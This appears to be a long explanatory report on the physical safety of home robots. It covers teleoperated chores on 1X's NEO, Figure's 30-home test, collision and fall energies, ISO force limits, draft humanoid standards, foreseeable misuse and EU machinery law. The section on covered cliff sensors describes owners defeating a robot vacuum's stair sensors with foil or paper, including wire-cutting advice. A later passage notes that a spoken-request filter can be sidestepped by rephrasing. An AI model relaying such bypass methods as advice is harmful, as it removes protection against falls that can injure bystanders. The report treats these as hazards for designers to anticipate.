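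An expert who moves the robot with a virtual-reality headset is teleoperating it, which is more than the monitoring that "supervise" suggests. The phrase "by default" describes how NEO starts a chore but doesn't indicate how often it can finish one.

When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO around the time of the launch, every task needed a remote operator, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2025). SMARTmania describes an early press test in which the robot, with a person controlling all of its movements, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Because the robot was slow and unsteady even under human control, the test is evidence about the limits of its body and remote controls, but it provides little evidence about what NEO can do alone.

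1X sold its first year's production of NEO, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch, according to a 1X press release (2026). *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that almost a year later, in October 2026, MIT Technology Review judged that NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks.

Remote help is also harder to share among general-purpose robots than among delivery robots. An operator may be able to help a delivery robot by choosing a route and then turn to another robot. Folding laundry takes continuous control of two hands, so an expert can help only one household at a time. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, and each expert could fill 35 hours a week with sessions, 1X would need about 290 full-time experts. It plans to be able to build more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. With 100,000 robots in homes, it would need about 2,900 experts,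 and more if owners all wanted help at the same time of day.

If an hour of an expert's time costs $25, a one-hour session each week would also cost 1X about $108 a month, out of a $499 subscription. 1X therefore has a good reason to make the robot more independent.

A remote operator can also take a robot outside its operating limits. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. If such a limit exists only in the operators' instructions, an owner might persuade one of them to move a hot pan. A limit in the robot's software would apply whoever was in control.

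### Figure's test without help

In January 2026 Figure, another humanoid maker, released a four-minute demonstration of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher. Figure described it in *Introducing Helix 02* as having "no resets and no human intervention". The technology site The Decoder pointed out the lack of information on error rates and on how many attempts the footage had taken. One run without help shows that the robot can do the task, but an owner also needs to know how often it fails.

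The 30-home test that Figure published in September 2026 is much more informative. Its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, using furniture already in the homes and objects that were not in the data for those tasks. Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and used one fixed version of the software for each task, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026). An attempt failed if the robot did not finish the whole task or if a human intervened for safety.

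In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking at most one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold each towel so that the four corners were within an inch of each other. On the bed, it had to get the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third and leave the fabric smooth.

These rules are demanding because one mistake makes the whole attempt a failure. If the robot had a 96% chance of handling each toy correctly, it would clear all 14 about 56% of the time, which is also its overall success rate.

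Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts overall. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about five percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the robot made an average of 14 attempts in each home, and an awkward bedroom could affect several of them.

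Under the rule on interventions, Figure's score drops when a person steps in. This prevents the problem in the 1,000-trip example, where a delivery company's record shows no collisions because remote operators prevented them.

The homes may also have been easier than a buyer's, with no toddler or dog in the way, because Figure had rented them, as its chief executive Brett Adcock (2026) wrote when he posted four hours of footage. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the results have had no independent peer review, and that a household product would have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

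### Arguments over remote help

The strongest reason to provide remote help is that a robot that can stop and ask a person, instead of guessing, makes fewer risky decisions, and chores such as folding towels still get done. Remote sessions also produce examples of chores the robot cannot do yet. According to SMARTmania, 1X uses these examples to train NEO's software, and Børnich speaks of a kind of social contract in which early buyers contribute data from their homes. 1X says that sharing data is optional.

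The Robot Report, a trade publication, argues that 1X should offer NEO mainly as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. Somebody who cannot travel could then take a cleaning job in another city. But if the remote sessions train the robot well, they also reduce the need for remote workers. The Kiwi workers' reported wage also suggests that some of these jobs would go wherever labour is cheapest.

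Privacy is harder to protect in a home than on a sidewalk. Supporters of remote help reply that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes, while sceptics worry about hackers, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The worry is realistic, since Andreas Makris took control of a Yarbo mower from another continent. Someone who took over a humanoid could move it around the house, use its arms and see through its cameras.

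1X requires the owner to schedule each session and then admit the expert by voice or phone. It also promises to blur people in the video, though SMARTmania points out that this does not hide letters on the table. Lights around NEO's ears change colour while an expert is connected, which informs the owner, but a visitor who doesn't know what the colour means may not realise that a stranger is watching.

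Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests at an event in October 2024. According to SMARTmania, people controlled part of the robots' work remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

People in the room with a robot need to know whether a person is controlling it at that moment, while city regulators need statistics. Washington already requires delivery companies to report on their robots' trips. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes reporting the number of human interventions per task, or per shift for continuous work, as a standard figure for deployed robots.

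A company could lower its intervention count without improving its robots by telling operators to wait longer before stepping in. Reports would be more useful if they also gave the reason for each intervention, how long the robot waited for an answer, and whether the operator gave advice or took over the steering. In the 1,000-trip example, a city could use those details to estimate how many of the 50 interventions had prevented an accident.

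## Low mass, speed and force as a safety margin

If a robot's sensors fail to detect a person and no remote operator steps in, the severity of any injury depends on how heavy the robot is, how fast it is moving and how hard it can push. Engineers call a robot inherently safe if it does little harm even in this situation. The protection comes from the robot's physical properties, so it still works when the software fails.

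The table compares the kinetic energy of several robots. The masses and speeds for the vacuum, the mower and the warehouse robot are illustrative. The other rows use the weight and top speed of Kiwibot's robots in Pittsburgh, the City of Boston's limits for delivery robots, and the figures for DoorDash's Dot.

| Robot | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 3.5 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.16 J |
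| Robotic mower | 10 kg | 0.5 m/s | 1.25 J |
| Kiwibot, empty | 15.4 kg | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) | 25 J |
| Delivery robot at Boston's limits | 68 kg | 2.2 m/s (5 mph) | 170 J |
| Warehouse robot | 1,000 kg | 1.5 m/s | 1,125 J |
| Dot in a bike lane | 159 kg | 8.9 m/s (20 mph) | 6,350 J |

The warehouse robot has about 7,000 times the kinetic energy of the vacuum. A delivery robot at Boston's weight and speed limits has 34 times the 5 J that the European standard allows a mower in a collision. To stay within 5 J, it would have to slow to 0.38 m/s, and a one-mile delivery would take 70 minutes. Delivery and warehouse robots therefore have to detect people before reaching them, whereas a vacuum can rely on contact to detect them.

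### Where the energy figure misleads

When a heavy robot hits somebody who is free to move, most of its energy stays in the movement of the robot and the person after the impact. The energy that can deform either of them is at most

E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

and m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. For the one-tonne warehouse robot and a 75 kg adult, this gives about 78 J instead of 1,125 J. But if the adult is standing against a wall, they can't move away, and the whole 1,125 J has to go into the robot's bumper, the wall and the person. The motors may then keep pushing.

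A collision with a robot can also knock a person to the ground. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study in which researchers used crash-test dummies to assess collisions with service robots and personal mobility devices. They predicted severe head injuries when people hit the ground after the first impact, and suggested absorbent materials or a lower impact speed. Neither would help somebody who trips over a stationary robot vacuum, since almost all the energy in that fall comes from the person's own height.

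The same force does more harm over a smaller area. A 50 N push from a flat panel of 50 cm² produces a pressure of 1 N/cm². The same push through a screwdriver tip of 0.05 cm² produces 1,000 N/cm².

### Force limits for each part of the body

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for industrial robots that work alongside people, sets force limits for 12 regions of the body. It has one limit for sustained contact, such as a hand trapped against a table, and usually allows twice as much in a brief impact. Five of the regions are:

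| Body region | Sustained contact | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N |

The lower-leg values are the same as the mower's collision limits, which is reasonable for a low machine that hits people who are standing. But a mower that pushed a child's face with 130 N would apply twice the limit for the face. If the vacuum's bumper gives by one centimetre, the peak force is about 32 N, which is within the limit even for the face of someone lying on the floor.

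The specification also limits pressure. To set these limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until it began to hurt. Each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the results. Taken literally, this means three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower pressure. The force limits come from a review of earlier literature.

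Both sets of limits are open to dispute. Pain usually starts well before injury, so a robot kept within limits based on pain may have to move more slowly than avoiding injury requires. Limits based on injury would be more relevant, but researchers cannot injure volunteers, so they rely on dummies, cadavers and accident data. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* cites a criticism that tests on the cadavers of older adults give overly wide confidence intervals for the risk of injury.

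The limits may be too lenient for a home, because the Mainz volunteers were adults. Memmesheimer and colleagues object that industrial standards generally assume adults too. Children are shorter as well as more fragile, so a robot hand passing 85 cm above the floor is level with an adult's hip but with a two-year-old's face, where the permitted force is much lower.

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes the requirements for collaborative applications, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

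### Arms, grips and hot pans

The energy table covers only the movement of the whole machine. A general-purpose robot can stand still and hit somebody with its arm. If the person's chest behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the arm can stay within the force limit F only if its speed is no more than

v = F / √(μ × k)

ISO/TS 15066 gives the human chest a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg. With these values, a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg may move at up to 0.93 m/s. Picking up a 3 kg pan lowers the limit to 0.73 m/s. The robot's speed limit must therefore account for the mass of whatever it is holding.

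Grip force is harder to limit because the robot needs it to work. Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A robot that lifted such a box by squeezing it between two flat hands would have to press from each side with a force of

F = m × g / (2 × c)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the coefficient of friction. With c at 0.5, this is about 223 N, well above the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. A gripper that hooks under the box could press less, but only on boxes with a suitable edge or handle.

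Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Robert Gruendel, a former Figure engineer who led the company's robot safety work, sued it in November 2025. Gruendel alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives that its robots could fracture a skull. He says that impact tests on the Figure 02 measured forces twenty times the threshold of pain, which he estimated to be more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in its steel door.

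Figure calls the allegations falsehoods and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Even if his measurements are right, they show what the arm could do at the speed he tested, which he called "super-human". A reliable speed limit could keep the arm far below that speed, so it matters whether, as he also alleges, the company removed a safety feature because its chief engineer disliked how it looked.

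Carried objects can be dangerous at any speed. Half a litre of cooking oil at 180 °C holds about 130,000 J more heat than at body temperature, which is about 20 times the kinetic energy of Dot at full speed. A robot could slowly tip a pan of this oil over a child without exceeding any force limit in ISO/TS 15066. 1X blocks cooking on NEO, which addresses this hazard much more directly than soft arms could.

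### When switching off makes a robot fall

Unlike a vacuum, a two-legged robot may fall over when it loses power. The fall releases

E = m × g × h

where h is the distance that the robot's centre of mass drops. For a 60 kg humanoid and a drop of 0.9 m, this is about 530 J. The same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 30 J of kinetic energy. A speed limit can reduce the 30 J, but a stationary humanoid still has the 530 J.

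Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, according to techAU. With the same drop, it would release about 1,140 J, roughly the kinetic energy of the one-tonne warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s.

The head of a falling robot lands fastest. If a 1.7 m robot topples like a stiff rod, its head reaches the floor at

v = √(3 × g × L)

where L is the robot's height, or about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. An attentive adult might step clear in that time, but a toddler or somebody in bed probably would not. A robot that bent its knees on the way down would land more gently, provided its knees still worked.

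The protective field of a warehouse robot can shrink almost to nothing when the robot stops, but a standing humanoid can fall in any direction, so people are out of its reach only if they are at least its own height away. For Digit 5, which is 1.81 m tall, the area to keep clear is a circle of about 10 square metres, larger than many kitchens.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company's third-generation Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with that controller failed, the robot fell. The company has since put a safety controller inside the robot and introduced a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered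 until the robot can stop without falling over.

A category 1 stop works only while the battery, motors and balance software are working. If a knee motor fails or the battery disconnects, the robot cannot make a controlled halt. Because the motors stay powered during the stop, pressing the emergency stop does not immediately free somebody whose arm is caught. A designer has to choose between letting the robot go limp, which may drop it on the person, and keeping it powered while it moves to a stable position.

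Agility Robotics says these measures were not enough, and that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. The company sells robots for such fenced areas, so it benefits from high safety standards that its competitors have not met. But it also wants to sell robots that work without barriers, which makes its admission that earlier ones needed them more convincing.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) divides 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types. The most common was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%), followed by a blow from an arm or torso, with 15. Dropped objects accounted for 11 and harm from tools for nine, together slightly more than falls. The counts are not adjusted for hours of use, so they do not give an injury rate, but they suggest that preventing falls would leave most of the hazards in place.

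### Lighter, softer and lower robots

One response is to build a lighter robot. 1X gives NEO's weight as 66 lb (30 kg), so with a 0.9 m drop it would release about 265 J. That is less than a quarter of Digit 5's energy, but still more than 1,600 times the energy of a moving vacuum. Carrying a load reduces the advantage of its low weight. 1X says NEO can carry 55 lb (25 kg), and a box of that weight held 1 m above the floor adds another 245 J.

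NEO also has tendon drives, in which motors pull on cords to move the joints. This can reduce the need for high gear ratios, which make an arm behave as if it were heavier. A gear that slows the motor by a factor of N multiplies the motor's inertia at the joint by N². For a fairly large motor with a moment of inertia of 0.0001 kg·m², a 100:1 gear has the same effect as adding 4 kg to a hand half a metre from the joint, while a 10:1 gear adds only 40 grams. A low-geared arm is also easier to push away if it traps someone.

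A soft cover lets an arm move faster and still be safe. If the 4 kg arm from the earlier example has a foam cover that compresses by 1 cm for every 100 N, the maximum speed at which it can safely hit a chest rises from 0.93 to about 1.7 m/s. The foam has to be at least 2.8 cm thick, which is easy on a forearm but impractical on a fingertip.

The best measurements of padding in falls come from *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026). In its tests, a humanoid called the PM01 fell after slipping, hitting an obstacle or losing power. With soft protectors, it fell and recovered more than 30 times in a row without visible damage. The protectors reduced the area of its surface exposed to pressures above 10 megapascals from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres, or from about 6% of the surface to 1.3%.

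These tests measured how well the robot survived. Ten megapascals is 1,000 N/cm², about four times the pressure that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the breastbone in a brief impact, so a part of the robot that stays below that threshold could still hurt somebody badly. But a person is softer than a floor and would spread the load. Dropping the robot onto an instrumented dummy would show which effect matters more.

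Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a humanoid that can work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). When Digit 5 detects somebody at a distance, it moves aside or waits. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down as a precaution, as TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes. If sitting reduces the remaining drop from 0.9 to 0.4 m, the energy of a fall decreases from about 1,140 to 510 J, and a robot resting stably on the floor should not fall at all.

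The manoeuvre works only if the robot detects the person early enough, and inherent safety was supposed to avoid relying on detection. It also suits a warehouse better than a home, where somebody is often within two metres, so the robot would spend much of the day sitting down.

A wheeled base is simpler. A robot with arms on a wide, heavy base stays upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works again. It can still tip if it brakes too hard. With its centre of mass 80 cm above the floor and 25 cm behind the front edge of its base, the limit is

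a = g × 0.25 / 0.80

or about 3 m/s². Lifting a heavy object to a high shelf moves the centre of mass up and forwards and lowers the limit. The designer also gives up stairs, which is a considerable loss for a home robot but much less of one in a single-storey warehouse.

### Standards for robots that can fall

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including soft mechanisms and ways to handle falls. Far fewer dealt with standards, which Sárosi found lagged behind the technology.

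Three ISO standards have not fully covered self-balancing robots used in workplaces, as ISO explained when it proposed a new one. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to close that gap. It covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. The committee was consulting on the draft in June 2026, and TecnoAndroid reported in September that the review was still under way, with a vote by ISO's member countries to follow.

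Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects the ISO humanoid safety standard to be published around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, so its first customers will probably have to judge the robot's safety without a finished standard. Agility is helping to write the standard and may be able to build to the draft, but the requirements could still change.

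The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid steered entirely by a remote worker, even in a factory.

For homes and other non-industrial places, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The published edition dates from 2014, long before companies began selling humanoids to households. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases some requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. ISO's summary does not mention balance or falling.

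According to ISO, the replacement was registered for formal approval in July 2025. It was still in the approval phase in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, which suggests that the company expects publication in 2026.

Another project, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, could eventually narrow the divide between workplaces and homes by setting requirements common to industrial and service robots. But it would be only a type B standard, so the rules for a humanoid falling in a home would still come mainly from ISO 13482.

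## Foreseeable misuse and the instruction manual

A light, slow robot can still be dangerous if a child rides on it, or if its owner tapes over its sensors or asks it to carry hot oil. Makers cannot prevent all such misuse, but under safety standards and EU law they are expected to plan for the likely kinds.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the current edition of ISO 12100, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Two drafts of a replacement failed their votes, and a third came out in summer 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*.

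The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), gives examples of behaviour that can lead to foreseeable misuse, such as carelessness, a reflex when the machine malfunctions, taking the "path of least resistance", and the actions of children. The designer's risk assessment excludes misuse that is illegal or hard to predict, except for cyber threats that could affect safety. A designer therefore has to consider both a toddler sitting on a mower and a hacker taking control of it.

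### Why the manual comes last

ISO 12100 requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. **Safe design:** remove the hazard or make it less severe, for example by giving a mower small pivoting blades.
2. **Guards and protective devices:** keep people away from the remaining hazard with a shell around the blades and a lift sensor.
3. **Information for the user:** describe the risks that are left, in the manual and on signs.

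In the 2025 draft, ISO justifies this order on the grounds that features built into the machine are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or be defeated and users may not follow warnings or instructions. Only the first step can eliminate a hazard. A manufacturer may not use a warning in place of a practicable design change or guard.

A warning works only if somebody reads it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. If, for illustration, 60% of owners read a warning, 70% of those remember it and 80% of those follow it, it protects about a third of households (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 34%). ISO bases its ranking on experience and gives no compliance rate. Professionals also neglect instructions, and users of industrial laser scanners often neglected supplements. Bystanders, such as a child on the lawn, have had no chance to read the warning.

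### Who can keep each limit

The table sorts eleven limits into three groups: those the machine already enforces, at least partly, those it could enforce with another sensor or better software, and those that depend entirely on the owner. The first four limits come from the safety signs in BSI's mower standard, and the others come from the manufacturers' instructions and statements described earlier.

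| Limit | Who can keep it |
|---|---|
| Mower: read the instructions first | Only the owner |
| Mower: keep a safe distance while it runs | Machine could, by stopping its blades when someone approaches |
| Mower: disable it before lifting or working on it | Machine does in part, through the lift sensor |
| Mower: do not ride on it | Machine could, by detecting the extra weight |
| Mower: do not route it across a public footpath | Only the owner |
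| Mower: map the lawn again after moving the reference station | Machine could, if the station detected that it had moved |
| Vacuum: leave the lights on for the camera | Machine could, by measuring the light and waiting |
| Vacuum: clear away cords and pet waste before the first mapping run | Only the owner |
| NEO: no cooking | Machine does |
| NEO: stay out of rooms the owner has marked | Machine does |
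| NEO: nothing very hot, heavy or sharp | Machine could, if its software checked the object |

The machine enforces three of these limits, could enforce five more, and has to leave three to the owner. Eleven hand-picked examples cannot represent whole manuals, and some of the classifications are debatable. For instance, a mower's app could compare the mower's route with a street map, although the map would be missing many footpaths.

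The five limits that a machine could enforce are the most useful for a designer to examine. A 12 kg toddler on a 10 kg mower more than doubles the load on the wheels, which a simple sensor should detect. The sensor would raise the mower's price and might also stop the mower when a branch fell on it.

### Covered cliff sensors

Users sometimes misuse a product to work around its errors. A cliff sensor treats a missing infrared reflection as a drop, so some robot vacuums won't clean black carpet. In *Falling into a Black Carpet*, a thread on the forum of the retailer RobotShop, Hansen asked how to switch off the cliff sensors on his Roomba 570, although his home also had stairs and a sunken family room. He covered the sensors with aluminium foil, which worked for about five runs, until it was apparently too battered to reflect the light properly.

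Other owners in the thread used crumpled foil, pieces of a manila folder or a white plastic tub cut to leave a small gap in front of the sensor. One had spent $25,000 on a black media room with no stairs. A contributor labeled "Expert" recommended white paper and explained how to cut and solder the sensor wires so that the robot would never detect a cliff. Smart Geek Home, a consumer website, also describes the paper method, but it discourages most owners from using it and warns them never to do so if the robot could fall.

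Covering the sensors makes little difference to safety in the media room, but in Hansen's home it removes the main protection at the stairs. Another suggestion in the thread, to cover the sensors and guard the stairs with virtual walls, gives weaker protection because a virtual wall with a flat battery won't stop the robot.

Nobody in the thread reports a robot falling, but owners whose robots had broken might not have posted there. ISO also cautions designers that a lack of accidents is not evidence of low risk.

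The 2025 draft tells designers to look for reasons why people might defeat a safeguard. At least three of the listed reasons apply here: the cliff sensor interferes with what the owner wants, prevents the robot from doing a task, and seems unsuitable to an owner who knows the floor is solid. A manufacturer that has received complaints about black carpet can therefore hardly claim that the foil was unforeseeable.

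A warning against covering the sensors is the cheapest response, but it probably would not have changed Hansen's mind, because he already knew what the sensors were for and would still have needed his carpet cleaned.

One owner in the thread proposed an app setting for turning the sensors off. The robot could then at least register that they were off and turn them back on after each run. Without this, an owner who covers the sensors once a week to clean a black rug, and forgets to uncover them one time in 20, would start two or three ordinary runs a year without edge detection, and the robot could fall down the stairs on any of them.

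The setting could also apply only to a marked area around the rug, with the sensors active everywhere else. The robot's position on its map may be wrong by half a metre, so the marked area would have to stay well away from any stairs, and the robot still couldn't clean a black rug at the top of a staircase.

Another owner suggested a beacon whose "safe to clean" signal would override the cliff sensors while the robot received it. If the beacon's battery ran out, the sensors would take over again, so the beacon would fail more safely than the virtual walls. The main danger would be that somebody had moved the beacon, or that its signal reached past the rug to the stairs.

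A better sensor, which iRobot says its newer models have, removes the reason for the foil but does not help people who own older robots.

A maker could also have the robot check for covered sensors. When somebody lifts the robot and its wheels drop, the cliff sensors should no longer detect a floor. If they still do, something is probably covering them, and the robot could refuse to start. On its own, this check would stop the robot without solving the owner's problem, and some owners would look for another way round it. For a new model, the strongest combination is a better sensor with this check as a backup. For robots already in homes that can receive updates, a setting limited to one area and one run would be more useful than another warning.

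### What the law requires

In the EU, the order of measures is also a legal duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Several of its requirements deal directly with misuse:

- The manufacturer must design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk.
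- Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass.
- The instructions must warn against kinds of misuse that experience has shown might occur.
- Non-professional users must receive the essential safety information on paper, even if the full instructions are digital.
- Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

A cliff sensor that an owner can defeat with a piece of paper would be hard to reconcile with the rule on bypassing. But the regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules, which probably exempts most robot vacuums. Robotic mowers have their own standard under the Machinery Directive and should remain covered. A humanoid that does housework is harder to classify, because its maker could argue that it is a household appliance. The same model would not be exempt if the company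 sold it for warehouse use.

Gowling WLG writes that foreseeable misuse will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties. The regulation's definition does not mention them, but a separate clause has a similar effect by requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". A manufacturer whose mowers worldwide all share one password would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

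The rules for robots that use artificial intelligence are still changing. The Machinery Regulation will require an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and can change their own behaviour. Under a law adopted in July 2026, the technical obligations for high-risk systems in the EU's separate AI Act do not apply directly to machinery, as EUROGIP explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

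Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* says the Commission has until August 2028 to do this, and objects that machinery makers have no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. That is a real gap in areas such as training data quality, although the general duties to assess risks and design for foreseeable misuse still apply.

Liability law matters after somebody has been hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective. In the United States, an injured person can sue over an inadequate warning. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a warning generally does not excuse a maker that could reasonably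 have adopted a safer design.

A company that warned owners not to cover the cliff sensors might still have to explain why it had not fitted better ones. Covering the sensors could weaken an owner's own claim, but that reasoning would not apply to a child hit by the falling robot at the bottom of the stairs.

### Robots that accept any spoken request

Both ISO and the EU define intended use as use in accordance with the instructions. This works well for a mower, whose manual can describe one job. But the maker of a home robot has to address the risk of carrying a pan of hot oil whether or not the manual allows it. If the manual invites the owner to ask for anything, carrying the pan is an intended use. If the manual forbids it, carrying the pan is a foreseeable misuse, because some owners will ask anyway.

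A manufacturer cannot foresee every misuse by examining each possible request in advance. With 50 actions, 200 objects and 10 places in the home, there are 100,000 combinations. A specialist who spent one minute on each would need about 42 working weeks, and the resulting list would still not distinguish a hot pan from a cold one.

A filter on the owner's words would also miss many dangerous requests. It might reject "carry the hot pan" but accept "tidy the cooker", which can lead to the same movement. A temperature sensor in the robot's hand could stop it from lifting anything above 50 °C, however the owner phrased the request. Limits on weight, speed and force also apply whatever the wording. None of these limits would stop the robot from giving a baby a grape, which is cool and light but could choke the child. To prevent that, the maker has to block the task itself or make sure the robot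 recognises the danger.

The Machinery Regulation prohibits robots with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". "Any household chore" is too vague for a laboratory to test, so a maker covered by this rule would probably have to list the permitted tasks. A company that advertised a robot for every chore but excluded half of them in the manual would face a similar problem under the rule on sales literature.

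Children will also talk to the robot, and may ask it to lift or chase them. A maker could restrict most requests to adults whose voices the robot recognises, but anyone should be able to tell it to stop, just as anyone can press the stop button on a mower.

Strict limits can encourage misuse. Fresh tea is often hotter than 50 °C, so a robot with the temperature limit described above would not bring anyone a cup. The owner might then wrap the cup in a towel to keep the sensor from detecting the heat, and later do the same with a hot pan.
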